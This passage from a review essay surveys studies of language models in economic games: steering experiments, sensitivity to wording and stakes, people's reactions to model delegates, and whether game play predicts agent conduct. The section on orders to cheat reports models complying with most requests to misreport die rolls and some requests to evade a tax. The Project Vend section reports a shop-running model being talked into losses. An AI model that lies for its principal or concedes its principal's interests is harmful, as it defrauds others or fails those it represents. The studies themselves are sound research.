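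Under the neutral prompt, adding the adjustment moved gifts towards an equal split and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The adjustment also affected other games. Investors in the trust game sent 16.4 per cent of their money without it, 43.2 per cent when the researchers added it and 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game changed in the same directions. The model probably uses some of the same internal features in all of these games, because a separate memorised answer for each would not easily explain the results.

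The prompt stayed the same while the features changed, so the experiment shows that changing these features is enough to change the gift, which a correlation between features and gifts couldn't show. But the experiment doesn't show that the features represent altruism. The adjustment made responders in the ultimatum game demand more, whereas an altruist would accept less. A preference for equal splits would fit the results better.

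A simple pull towards larger numbers would also explain this result, because every prompt used to find the features asked how much the other player should get. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and the model's answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and the model may have given it such a high probability that a pull towards larger numbers could not change the response. Asking how much the model would *keep* would be a better check, since a generous answer would then be a smaller number.

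The experiment also doesn't show how the features arose. Imitation, ratings and the assistant role could each have produced them. Repeating the procedure on the base version of the same model would show whether they existed before its further training. The researchers studied only one small model, so the features behind giving may be different in larger models.

### Does a company's training method explain cooperation?

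Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate more because of constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles. The evidence is that they cooperate more on average than other companies' models and that their explanations of their choices are similar. Anthropic's models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other models do. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how closely a model's wording matches that of its own company's models, Anthropic's models average 0.48 and OpenAI's average −0.60.

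Similar wording is weak evidence that two models cooperate to a similar degree. Haiku 4.5 writes in the same style as Anthropic's other models but cooperated much less than Opus 4.6, and differences between the partners they played with probably explain only part of that gap. Cooperation also varied widely among OpenAI's models and among Google's. If a company trained all its models in much the same way, the training method alone can't explain these differences.

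Still, more than one study shows the pattern for Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned in Li and Shirado's games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round of de Melo and colleagues' experiment. Something about how Anthropic makes its models probably encourages cooperation. But its models differ from others in their data, raters and training tasks, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these differences. Affonso accepts that observational data can't identify the cause, although the paper elsewhere treats cooperation as a product of training methods.

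Experiments can give better evidence about what causes these differences. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of one model on different invented documents, which changed how much the copies trusted people. Training content can therefore cause such differences. To test the claim about constitutional AI, a developer would need to train two copies of the same base model, one with the written principles and one without, and have both play the same games against the same partners.

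## Do the results survive changes of wording, stakes and language?

Many of the results don't survive these changes. Some models' cooperation rates shift by tens of percentage points when only the unit of the payoffs or the story around the game changes. Other models barely react to the same changes. Some of the shifts resemble how people respond when a familiar game is described differently.

### The same game in different units

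Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten doesn't change the equilibrium prediction, because defecting still earns more whatever the partner does. The prediction also stays the same for players who care about others in the way the Fehr–Schmidt model describes. A player's own payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs both grow tenfold, so the value of every outcome does too, and the player ranks the outcomes in the same order. A player with stable preferences of either kind should therefore play both versions the same way.

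*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction. (This is not the Han group that arranged models in a ring.) Six models played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the game presented as a criminal interrogation. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got no penalty and the cooperator got 10. The prompt told players to keep their total penalty low.

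The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used prompts in five languages. They also told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Ten repetitions of every combination gave 2,000 pairs of players per model and 12,000 in all. The paper's main results cover 10,000 pairs and leave out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because Google had labelled that version a preview.

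The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates, averaged over the languages. The last column gives the language in which the rate varied most across the ten scales.

| Model | All ten scales | Original penalties to 1,000 times | Largest range in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | 65–91% | 86 points (English) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | 58–68% | 45 points (English) |
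| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | 68–77% | 41 points (English) |
| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | 40–43% | 16 points (English) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | 40–45% | 31 points (French) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58–65% | 58–64% | 17 points (Vietnamese) |

Every model's cooperation rate varied more than chance would explain. In English, Grok cooperated 14 per cent of the time at the smallest scale and almost always at ten times the original penalties. But much of the change happened when the penalties were very small. From the original penalties upward, the other five models' rates moved by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Similarly, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no qualitative effect, although the models there also learned how similar their partner was to them. Scale is therefore probably less of a problem for experiments that use ordinary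 whole numbers than the full range of results suggests.

Grok cooperated 27 per cent of the time at the smallest scale. Its rate rose to 82 at a quarter of the original penalties, dropped to 63 at half, and later fell from 88 to 65 before rising to 87 again. Carelessness about small stakes can't explain this pattern, because a player who chose at random when little was at stake would cooperate about half the time at the smallest scale and then move steadily in one direction. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at least, the shifts between versions of the prompt aren't sampling noise either. When the researchers repeated four of its scales, the rates differed from the first run by less than 4 points.

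These averages are harder to interpret because no player was given a neutral character. Qwen3-235B cooperated 80 per cent of the time when told that it was selfish and 7 per cent when told that it was cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that it may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators, which is a sensible reading of a crime story. That can't fully explain the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At the two smallest scales they also cooperated more as selfish players, by 22 and 46 percentage points, but at larger scales they cooperated less as selfish players, even though the story was the same.

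Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt. At the original penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates in the same languages were 44, 37 and 26 per cent. Each figure comes from only 40 pairs. The Chinese and Arabic results are harder to interpret, because those prompts described penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward. A translated prompt also differs in more than its language, so the results are weak evidence about culture.

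Differences between languages aren't always large. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models bargain in an ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. With one version of the prompt, the first player's payoff didn't differ significantly between languages, but the second player's payoff was different in Gujarati than in English or Hindi.

### The same game as a different story

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) varied the setting of each game but kept the payoffs the same. The five settings were a meeting between chief executives, an international summit, an environmental negotiation, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played every combination of game and setting 300 times.

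Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used three games with different incentives. In the stag hunt, a player earns more by doing what the partner does, and in the snowdrift game by doing the opposite. In the harmony game, cooperating always earns more. A model that took the incentives into account would play the four games differently.

The setting affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the game did, and the model often defected even in the harmony game. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the harmony game and defected in the other two. Llama 2 distinguished all four games in three of the five settings, but the setting also affected its choices.

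Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4's choices depended more on the game's structure than on its context. That is true on average, but the prisoner's dilemma was a large exception. According to the summary in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, GPT-4 almost always cooperated in that game when the story was about friends and almost never in the other settings. Whether the game supported GPT-4's reputation for kindness therefore depended on whether the story was about friends or business.

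The later *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) only reanalysed the published data for the business and friendship settings, so it can't show whether newer models react the same way.

Some results have survived a change of wording. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 18.7 in the original. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed moderately more than before, but still much less than Llama. The researchers ran the retold version only once. Gao and Raffo found that labelling the options blue and yellow didn't remove their models' excess cooperation.

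Rewording a game's instructions can change an important part of a model's strategy without changing its average behaviour much. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, using both a human experiment's original instructions and a machine-refined version. Two of the three cooperation rates stayed at 88 per cent or higher in all four versions of the game. The third, apparently for cooperating after the partner has defected, fell from 86–100 per cent with the original wording to 0–8 per cent with the refined wording. GPT-4o thus appeared to go from forgiving most defections to retaliating against almost all of them. The cooperation rate it said it expected from others in that position also fell, from 50–64 per cent to 31–34 per cent, which suggests that the new wording changed how it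 interpreted the situation.

### Listing the possible answers

Even the format of the answer can affect a model's choice. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the students from the first large comparison. As dictators, all the models except Llama gave more than the students, but only Qwen offered more in the ultimatum game. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than the students and Qwen contributed less. GPT-4o gave half as a dictator and would accept $1 as a responder in all 100 sessions.

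The researchers then replaced the open question with a list of 21 options. The average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons (four models in five roles). The effect may be less serious than this count suggests. Most of the lists went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could no longer name $1 as its minimum. Also, when a model gives the same answer every time, even a tiny shift is statistically significant.

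Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a model receives its questions one at a time or all together. They used a different task, in which a model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, at changing exchange rates. Economists check such choices for contradictions. Someone who picks split A when split B is also within the budget shouldn't later pick B when A would use less of the budget. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, and a score of 0.75 means they would disappear only if the budgets shrank by a quarter.

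When asked one question at a time, GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored above 0.99, while people average between 0.86 and 0.97 in comparable experiments. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt lowered Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.76 and Qwen's from 0.99 to 0.89, but didn't lower the scores of the two larger models. A high score means that a model's choices are consistent with each other under one set of instructions, but its preferences may still differ under another set.

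### Telling a model to be selfish

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, by Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell, found that instructions to play a role affected how models behaved in games but did not fully determine it. This suggests that the games did not measure a fixed character, and that the models could not act out every role perfectly. The study gave three versions of GPT-3.5 cooperative, altruistic, selfish, competitive or neutral roles, each worded in three ways. The models played the dictator game once and a six-round prisoner's dilemma with four kinds of programmed partner.

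| Role | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is sensible, but the models didn't always distinguish between the roles. In the dictator game, altruistic players didn't give significantly more than cooperative ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two older versions cooperated less with defectors even when playing altruists, while the newest still cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time. Cooperative players treated a partner who always defected much like one who defected first and then copied their moves, although only the second would return their cooperation.

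Phelps and Russell had also expected selfish players to cooperate as little as possible, but the players cooperated more than that. I wouldn't count this as a failure, because a selfish player has good reason to cooperate for a while if the partner might cooperate in return.

The study also varied details such as capital letters, the labels and the order of the options. Phelps and Russell's statistical model estimates how much players differed because of these details and the wording of their role. If an average player cooperated 50 per cent of the time, a player one standard deviation above average would cooperate about 73 per cent. Switching from a neutral to a selfish role had a smaller effect than that in the model's reference condition.

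### When is a framing effect human?

Lorè and Heydari cite research in which people also made different choices depending on whether the same game was framed as a Wall Street venture or a community effort. A model that cooperates more with friends than with rival executives is therefore not necessarily unstable.

A story can change what a player reasonably expects without changing what she wants. For example, a player might cooperate only if she thinks her partner is at least 78 per cent likely to do the same. If a story about friends raises her estimate from 60 to 90 per cent, she will switch from defecting to cooperating. GPT-4's jump between settings could have the same cause. Researchers could test this by asking the model to estimate how likely its partner is to cooperate in each setting.

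That defence doesn't work for capital letters or a change of units, which give no information about the partner. People aren't perfectly consistent about such things either, but Han and colleagues point out that human responses to higher stakes are usually modest and tend to run in the same direction for a given game. The models they tested moved in different directions, and much of the change came at payoffs too small to matter to anyone. When irrelevant details change a model's choices about as much as a different partner or different incentives would, its average choice measures its response to one prompt rather than a stable preference.

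Results can be partly stable, and how stable they are can differ between games. In the dictator games of Einwiller and colleagues, the system prompt significantly affected how much the models gave, but equal splits remained common. It is therefore safer to claim that these models often split equally than to state their exact average gift.

### Playing for nothing

Economists pay people in experiments so that generosity costs them money, but Wang and colleagues describe the human evidence on real versus hypothetical payment as inconclusive. The studies that Han and colleagues review suggest that higher real stakes slightly reduce the share that dictators and proposers give, and barely change contributions to a public good. Higher pay also reduces the spread of people's choices more often than it changes the average. But most of these findings concern larger versus smaller payments, and paying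 people at all could have a larger effect than paying them more.

A model's choice in these games is weaker evidence of social preferences than a person's decision to give up real money. A person already has uses for $10, so the experimenter doesn't have to tell her to want it. A prompt can only describe a payment. If it also tells the model to earn as much as possible, as Phelps and Russell's did, a selfish choice may only show that the model followed the instruction. If the prompt states no goal, the model has to infer what the points are for.

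Wang and colleagues recommend describing the usual payment rules anyway, to keep the instructions close to those that people receive. In their budget task, leaving the rules out did not substantially change how consistent the models were. Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by having people play for imaginary money. Most of the students in the first large comparison probably had no cash at stake, so in this respect they matched the models better than paid subjects would have.

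### What a comparison should report

Published studies often omit basic information. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 and found that only four reported how many answers were unusable. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to test how far their results depend on such choices as the format of a role, the framing of the instructions and the way a model receives the history of play. Before a headline about kind or selfish models deserves trust, the study behind it should report:

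- the exact model version, its settings and the full prompt, including any role, goal or hint about what to choose
- the results for several wordings, orders of the options and payoff scales, and for each language the claim is meant to cover
- the format of the answers, the share that were unusable and what the researchers did with them
- whether the model understood the rules, and how its choices were distributed as well as their average
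- who the human players were, what they read and whether they earned money.

The margin of error should also include the variation between wordings. Suppose a model cooperates in 30, 50, 60 and 80 per cent of sessions under four reasonable wordings, with 1,000 sessions for each. Its average is 55 per cent, 18 points above the human figure of 37. Treating all 4,000 sessions as independent gives a standard error of less than one point, which makes the gap look far too large to be chance. But the four wordings are only a sample of the many that researchers could have used. Accounting for this raises the standard error to about 10 points, so a different choice of wordings could easily have erased the gap.

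## What happens when a model plays against a person or on a person's behalf?

In most experiments so far, a model's choices cost nobody any money. That changes when the other player is a person, or when the model decides for one. People treat a model somewhat worse than they treat each other, although this depends on how the model plays. Models that act for someone can give away more than that person would, and the models tested so far have usually cheated on the person's behalf when asked.

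### ChatGPT as a stand-in

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. An early version of ChatGPT could make the decisions for one player in each pair. That player still received the money, so anyone who treated the model badly was taking money from a person.

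In most versions of the experiment, the other player made each choice twice, once assuming a person was deciding and once assuming ChatGPT was. The table shows the averages. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five.

| Choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: investors who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
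| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperation | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but most are small. The largest is in trust. Distrust could also explain the lower cooperation, since players rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. But it can't explain why receivers in the trust game returned less, because their decision applies only once the investor has sent the money, when the investor can no longer affect the outcome. Players also reported caring less about equality when the AI made the decision, even though a person would bear the loss.

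In another version, players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. In every game, they chose much as they did with people, although they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that telling people about a model's involvement can backfire unless they also have reason to trust it. The design may exaggerate this effect, because asking players to choose once for a person and once for ChatGPT encourages them to treat the two differently, whereas players with an unknown partner chose only once.

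Players who could delegate decisions to ChatGPT did so 38 per cent of the time when their partner would know about it and 41 per cent when the partner wouldn't. They delegated the decision whether to trust their partner more than half the time, but their decision in the stag hunt only about a quarter of the time. These rates may overstate their confidence in ChatGPT, because players who delegated didn't have to write a reason for their choice. Letting players adapt ChatGPT to their personality by answering seven either-or questions didn't change how often they delegated or how their partners reacted.

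Secret delegation was hard to detect. The 647 raters could identify ChatGPT's decisions better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated, and even there they were right 56 per cent of the time. When they also saw the written reasons, they beat chance in four of the five games.

### Fair, selfish and altruistic agents

People cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that models can avoid it by acting fairly. (This is not the Wang group that tested how the format of the answer affects a model's choice.) In the 2026 study, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new partner in each round. Each partner sent two messages before choosing.

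The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents in one of three roles. Selfish agents tried to maximize their own payoff. Cooperative agents tried to help the other player and get the best joint result. Fair agents balanced the two players' interests but gave slightly more weight to their own. The prompts didn't tell any agent whether to cooperate or keep its promises.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. Among them, cooperation with fair agents was about the same as cooperation between students. The difference was a tenth of a standard deviation, which isn't significant, but with only 144 students in each group, a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation would also fit the data. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation lower with selfish ones. The main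 results were the same among students who didn't know what kind of partner they had.

The selfish agents' poor results are easy to explain. The cooperative agents may have failed because they always kept their promises, so a student could defect against them without risk and collect the highest payoff in the game. Students who played them were divided over whether others would exploit the agents or cooperate in return.

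Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than any other kind of partner, but occasionally broke these agreements. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited the risk of a loss or an unequal result. Students still rated the agents more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

Wang and colleagues also report that students cooperated most with agents that sometimes broke their promises. This pattern comes from pooling agents with different roles, which also differed in what they wrote, so it doesn't show that breaking promises encourages cooperation. Testing that would require agents that differ only in how often they break their promises.

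Dvorak and colleagues gave their players no feedback between games, so the players were reacting to the idea of ChatGPT and couldn't learn that it always cooperated. Wang and colleagues' students, however, saw the result of every round and could respond to how the agents played. The way a model plays can apparently overcome some of people's initial reluctance, at least when the model can talk to them first. But these agents weren't acting for anyone, so the experiment can't show whether a fair agent would also do well for a person it represented.

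### What people expect of a delegate

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate moves in the dictator and ultimatum games were. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, with neighbouring answers two thirds of a point apart.

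In the dictator game, people rated an equal split of £10 highest whether a person or a model made the decision. But they gave the model lower ratings for every gift from nothing to £7, with the largest drop, about 0.2 points, for gifts of £4 and £5. Since people rated even an equal split lower when a model chose it, part of the objection seems to be to delegating the decision at all.

Participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. For offers below half, their ratings didn't differ significantly between offers made by a person and offers made by a model. For offers above half, they rated rejection 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when a model had made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this to mean that people think a model shouldn't be too generous, because that is unfair to the person it acts for.

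This interpretation has two problems. If a model offers £8 and the responder refuses, the principal gets nothing instead of £2, so refusing is an odd way to protect her. In the dictator game, where a generous model also gives away the principal's money, people rated gifts of £8 or more about the same from a model as from a person. Perhaps responders thought a very generous offer from a model was probably a mistake.

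The study also found no significant difference in how people judged rejections by a person and rejections by a model acting on a person's behalf. People seem to accept that a model may turn down an unfair offer for them, even though this costs them money.

When their own money is at stake, people may want something different from what they call appropriate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose other people to play a modified dictator game for them. They tended to choose the agents who would give the least, and donations fell. But the paper's own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial in a game where a group must avoid a shared loss, so people don't always want a stingy delegate.

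### An early adviser

Many people used models for advice before models could do much on their behalf. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 what players should do and collected nearly 600,000 usable answers. On average, it advised dictators to give away €6.44 out of €10, more than twice what people give. It advised proposers in the ultimatum game to offer only €4.13, close to the human average.

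This is the wrong way round, because a proposer has an extra reason to be generous, which is to avoid rejection. When Schmidt and colleagues asked what a proposer has left after a rejection, the model always answered €10 instead of nothing. If rejection did leave the proposer with €10, there would be no need to raise an offer to avoid it, but this mistake doesn't explain why the model's advice to proposers was over €2 less generous.

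The model's advice depended partly on how the other player had behaved. For each extra euro the other player had given the dictator earlier, the model recommended giving about 45 cents more. But it recommended giving less after a €1 gift than when the prompt mentioned no gift. It also rarely advised responders to reject an offer, even one of €1.

The researchers compared this advice with what people do with their own money. People may well recommend more generosity than they practise, so a comparison with human advisers would be fairer. Not all models give such generous advice; Llama 3.3 70B's recommendations were low.

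### Orders to cheat

A delegate can also be too obedient when the person it acts for wants it to lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their main task, a person sees ten rolls of a die and reports them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

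The first two studies tested how honest people were when they delegated the reporting of die rolls to a simple program. People were much more willing to ask for cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to give the program explicit rules about what to report, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. That share fell to about 50 per cent when they chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, and to about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

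In the next study, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers gave the same instructions to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, and later gave the requests for full cheating (the maximum false report) to three other models. Nearly all the agents, human and machine, followed requests to be honest, but humans and models differed in how they responded to requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with these requests 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 per cent.

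A second experiment replaced the die with an earnings tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare no income, possibly because the dishonesty was more familiar or more clearly harmful. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating across the two tasks.

The human agents had a financial reason to obey. In the die task, one instruction was chosen at random, and agents earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted, up to 50 cents. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who responded honestly to a request for ten sixes would give up 40 cents if that instruction was chosen, yet about half of the human agents were honest.

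Köbis and colleagues argue that a person who lies for someone else feels a moral discomfort that a machine doesn't. Another possible explanation is that people misread vague requests. Human raters thought more of the instructions asked for only partial cheating than the principals who wrote them did. But the gap between people and machines remained when the researchers sorted the instructions by the raters' judgements, so misreading can't account for all of it.

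The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages, either to the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instructions. In the die task, all three messages worked on GPT-4. The other models usually kept cheating unless the principal's instructions ended with a flat ban on misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty and fairness weren't enough for these models, just as they weren't for the model merchants in the simulated market.

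All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But refusing could make them less popular. In another study, people chose agents to act for them by looking at the agents' past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### Is generosity a virtue in a delegate?

Mei and colleagues thought that models' generosity might suit them to negotiation and caregiving, but a model acting for someone is generous at that person's expense. Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma shows how both views can be right. Each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 1. The table combines these payoffs with the experiment's cooperation rates and assumes that people who decide for themselves cooperate 56 per cent of the time.

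| Who decides | Principal earns | Partner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4.37 | 4.37 | 8.73 |
| ChatGPT for the principal, openly | 2.96 | 6.53 | 9.49 |
| ChatGPT for the principal, secretly | 3.24 | 6.32 | 9.56 |
| ChatGPT for both | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The last row is the best argument for considerate delegates, because if everyone used one, everyone would earn more than people do on their own. A cooperative delegate can also make its principal's promise of good conduct credible. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment by Erlei in which people acted as experts selling a service to customers. Experts who cared about their customers could out-compete selfish ones by delegating to a model whose objective the customers could see. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted model experts less than human ones.

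Considerate bargaining may not cost much either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In the version that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, and others had asked them to bargain aggressively. Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect whether items sold, or the prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, where no one was trying hard to exploit a polite agent.

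The case for generosity is probably strongest in caregiving, because the person who benefits is often the one the model serves. But how a model divides $100 with a stranger is weak evidence of how patient or attentive it would be as a caregiver.

Generous delegates can hurt the people they represent. In the second row of the table, ChatGPT raised the total but cost its principal about a third of her expected earnings, while her partner earned about 50% more. A lawyer who settled a client's claim for half its value because she felt sorry for the defendant would be failing at her job. The good outcome in the last row is also unstable. If one principal switched to a delegate that always defected, her payoff would rise from 5 to 8 and the other's would fall to 1. The principals therefore still face the dilemma when they choose their delegates.

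In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered employees 25 per cent off, even though nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money, and Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

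Some of the losses had causes other than generosity. The model priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15. In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools largely ended the weeks of losses. One of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second model, acting as the shopkeeper's manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

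People may not notice when a weaker model gets them a worse deal. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned some employees a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Haiku got worse prices because it was less capable, not because it was more generous, but people would probably find needless concessions just as hard to spot.

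Making models more helpful or honest in general won't necessarily solve this problem. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty don't specify how an agent should protect its principal's interests against another party. It tested whether agents fell for manipulation or revealed information the other side could exploit, and found failures even in generally capable models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier training could override the user's preference.

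When a model negotiates for someone, the case against generosity is stronger than the case for it. Much of what makes a considerate negotiator useful, such as courtesy, honesty and looking for deals that benefit both sides, doesn't require giving away the principal's share. A principal who wants to be generous can tell the model so. But complete obedience would be a poor replacement for generosity, because the models that reported false die rolls were doing exactly what their principals wanted.

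The games could test loyalty more directly if researchers first asked the person a model plays for how she would split the money. A model that gives away half represents her well if she would have done the same, but makes a mistake if she would have given nothing. A dictator game that records only the amount given would rate the model as equally generous in both cases.

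## Does play in these games predict how models behave as agents?

Nobody has shown that play in economic games predicts how models behave as agents, that is, when they pursue a task over many steps, with tools and with real or realistic consequences. No published study seems to have tested the same set of models in both settings and reported how closely the results agree. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies of people, whose play only weakly predicts what they do elsewhere, and from studies that compare models' play between games or retell a game as a realistic story.

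### What a direct test would need

One way to test whether models' play in games predicts their behaviour as agents is to score many models on both and calculate the correlation between the scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. If the correlation were 0.3, cooperation in games would account for only 9 per cent of the variance in how models behave as agents.

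By a standard formula, such a study would need about 29 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Affonso's comparison had 25. Models from the same company also tend to resemble one another, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated models would.

Another test is to change how a model plays and see whether its agentic conduct changes too. Researchers already have methods for this. Zhang and colleagues raised and lowered one model's gifts by adjusting its internal state, and Kumar and colleagues made copies of a model more or less trusting by training them on invented documents. If a model made more generous in games also granted more discounts when it ran a shop, that would be good evidence that the same trait affects both. A correlation across models would be weaker evidence, because models also differ in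 general ability and in many other ways.

### What games predict about people

Economists have long argued about whether people's play in laboratory games predicts how they behave elsewhere. In 2007, Steven Levitt and John List made the sceptical case, arguing that choices in a laboratory depend on things that often differ outside it, such as the stakes, the context, who chooses to take part and how closely others are watching. List had earlier found that sports-card dealers in the laboratory tended to reward a generous offer with a better card. At a real card show, where buyers couldn't easily check a card's quality, dealers with little local reputation to protect mostly didn't.

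In a 2019 study, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had people play several social preference games, then put the same people in situations outside the laboratory where they could help or give. They also asked them about their past behaviour. Choices in the games explained little of what people did in those situations or reported doing in the past, and the earlier studies they reviewed gave mixed and mostly weak results.

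There are exceptions. In a 2005 study of borrowers in Peru, Dean Karlan found that people who returned more money in the trust game were more likely to repay their loans. Those who sent more money were, if anything, worse borrowers, perhaps because sending money is partly a gamble. So even when a game predicts behavior, it may not be the behavior its name suggests.

Noise probably explains part of the weakness. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

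true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the other measure),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that reflects lasting differences between players. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.4, researchers will observe only 0.24. A person who plays once and then meets one request for help provides two very noisy measurements.

A researcher can repeat a game with a model hundreds of times at little cost, which is harder to do with people, but repetition doesn't remove the effects of wording.

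### From one game to another

An easier question is whether play in one kind of game predicts play in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this on three open models. Each model played for up to five rounds with a programmed partner whose rule it was given. In one game the players contributed to a public good, in another they paid to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a common resource that could collapse. Their choices also helped or harmed the environment, but this environmental effect did not change what either player earned.

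The models separately answered 15 sets of simpler questions, mostly about dividing money or giving some up for the environment. Many of these are close relatives of the dictator game. The researchers then estimated what each model seemed to value, using the formula

m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × (gap between the payoffs) + v × environmental benefit.

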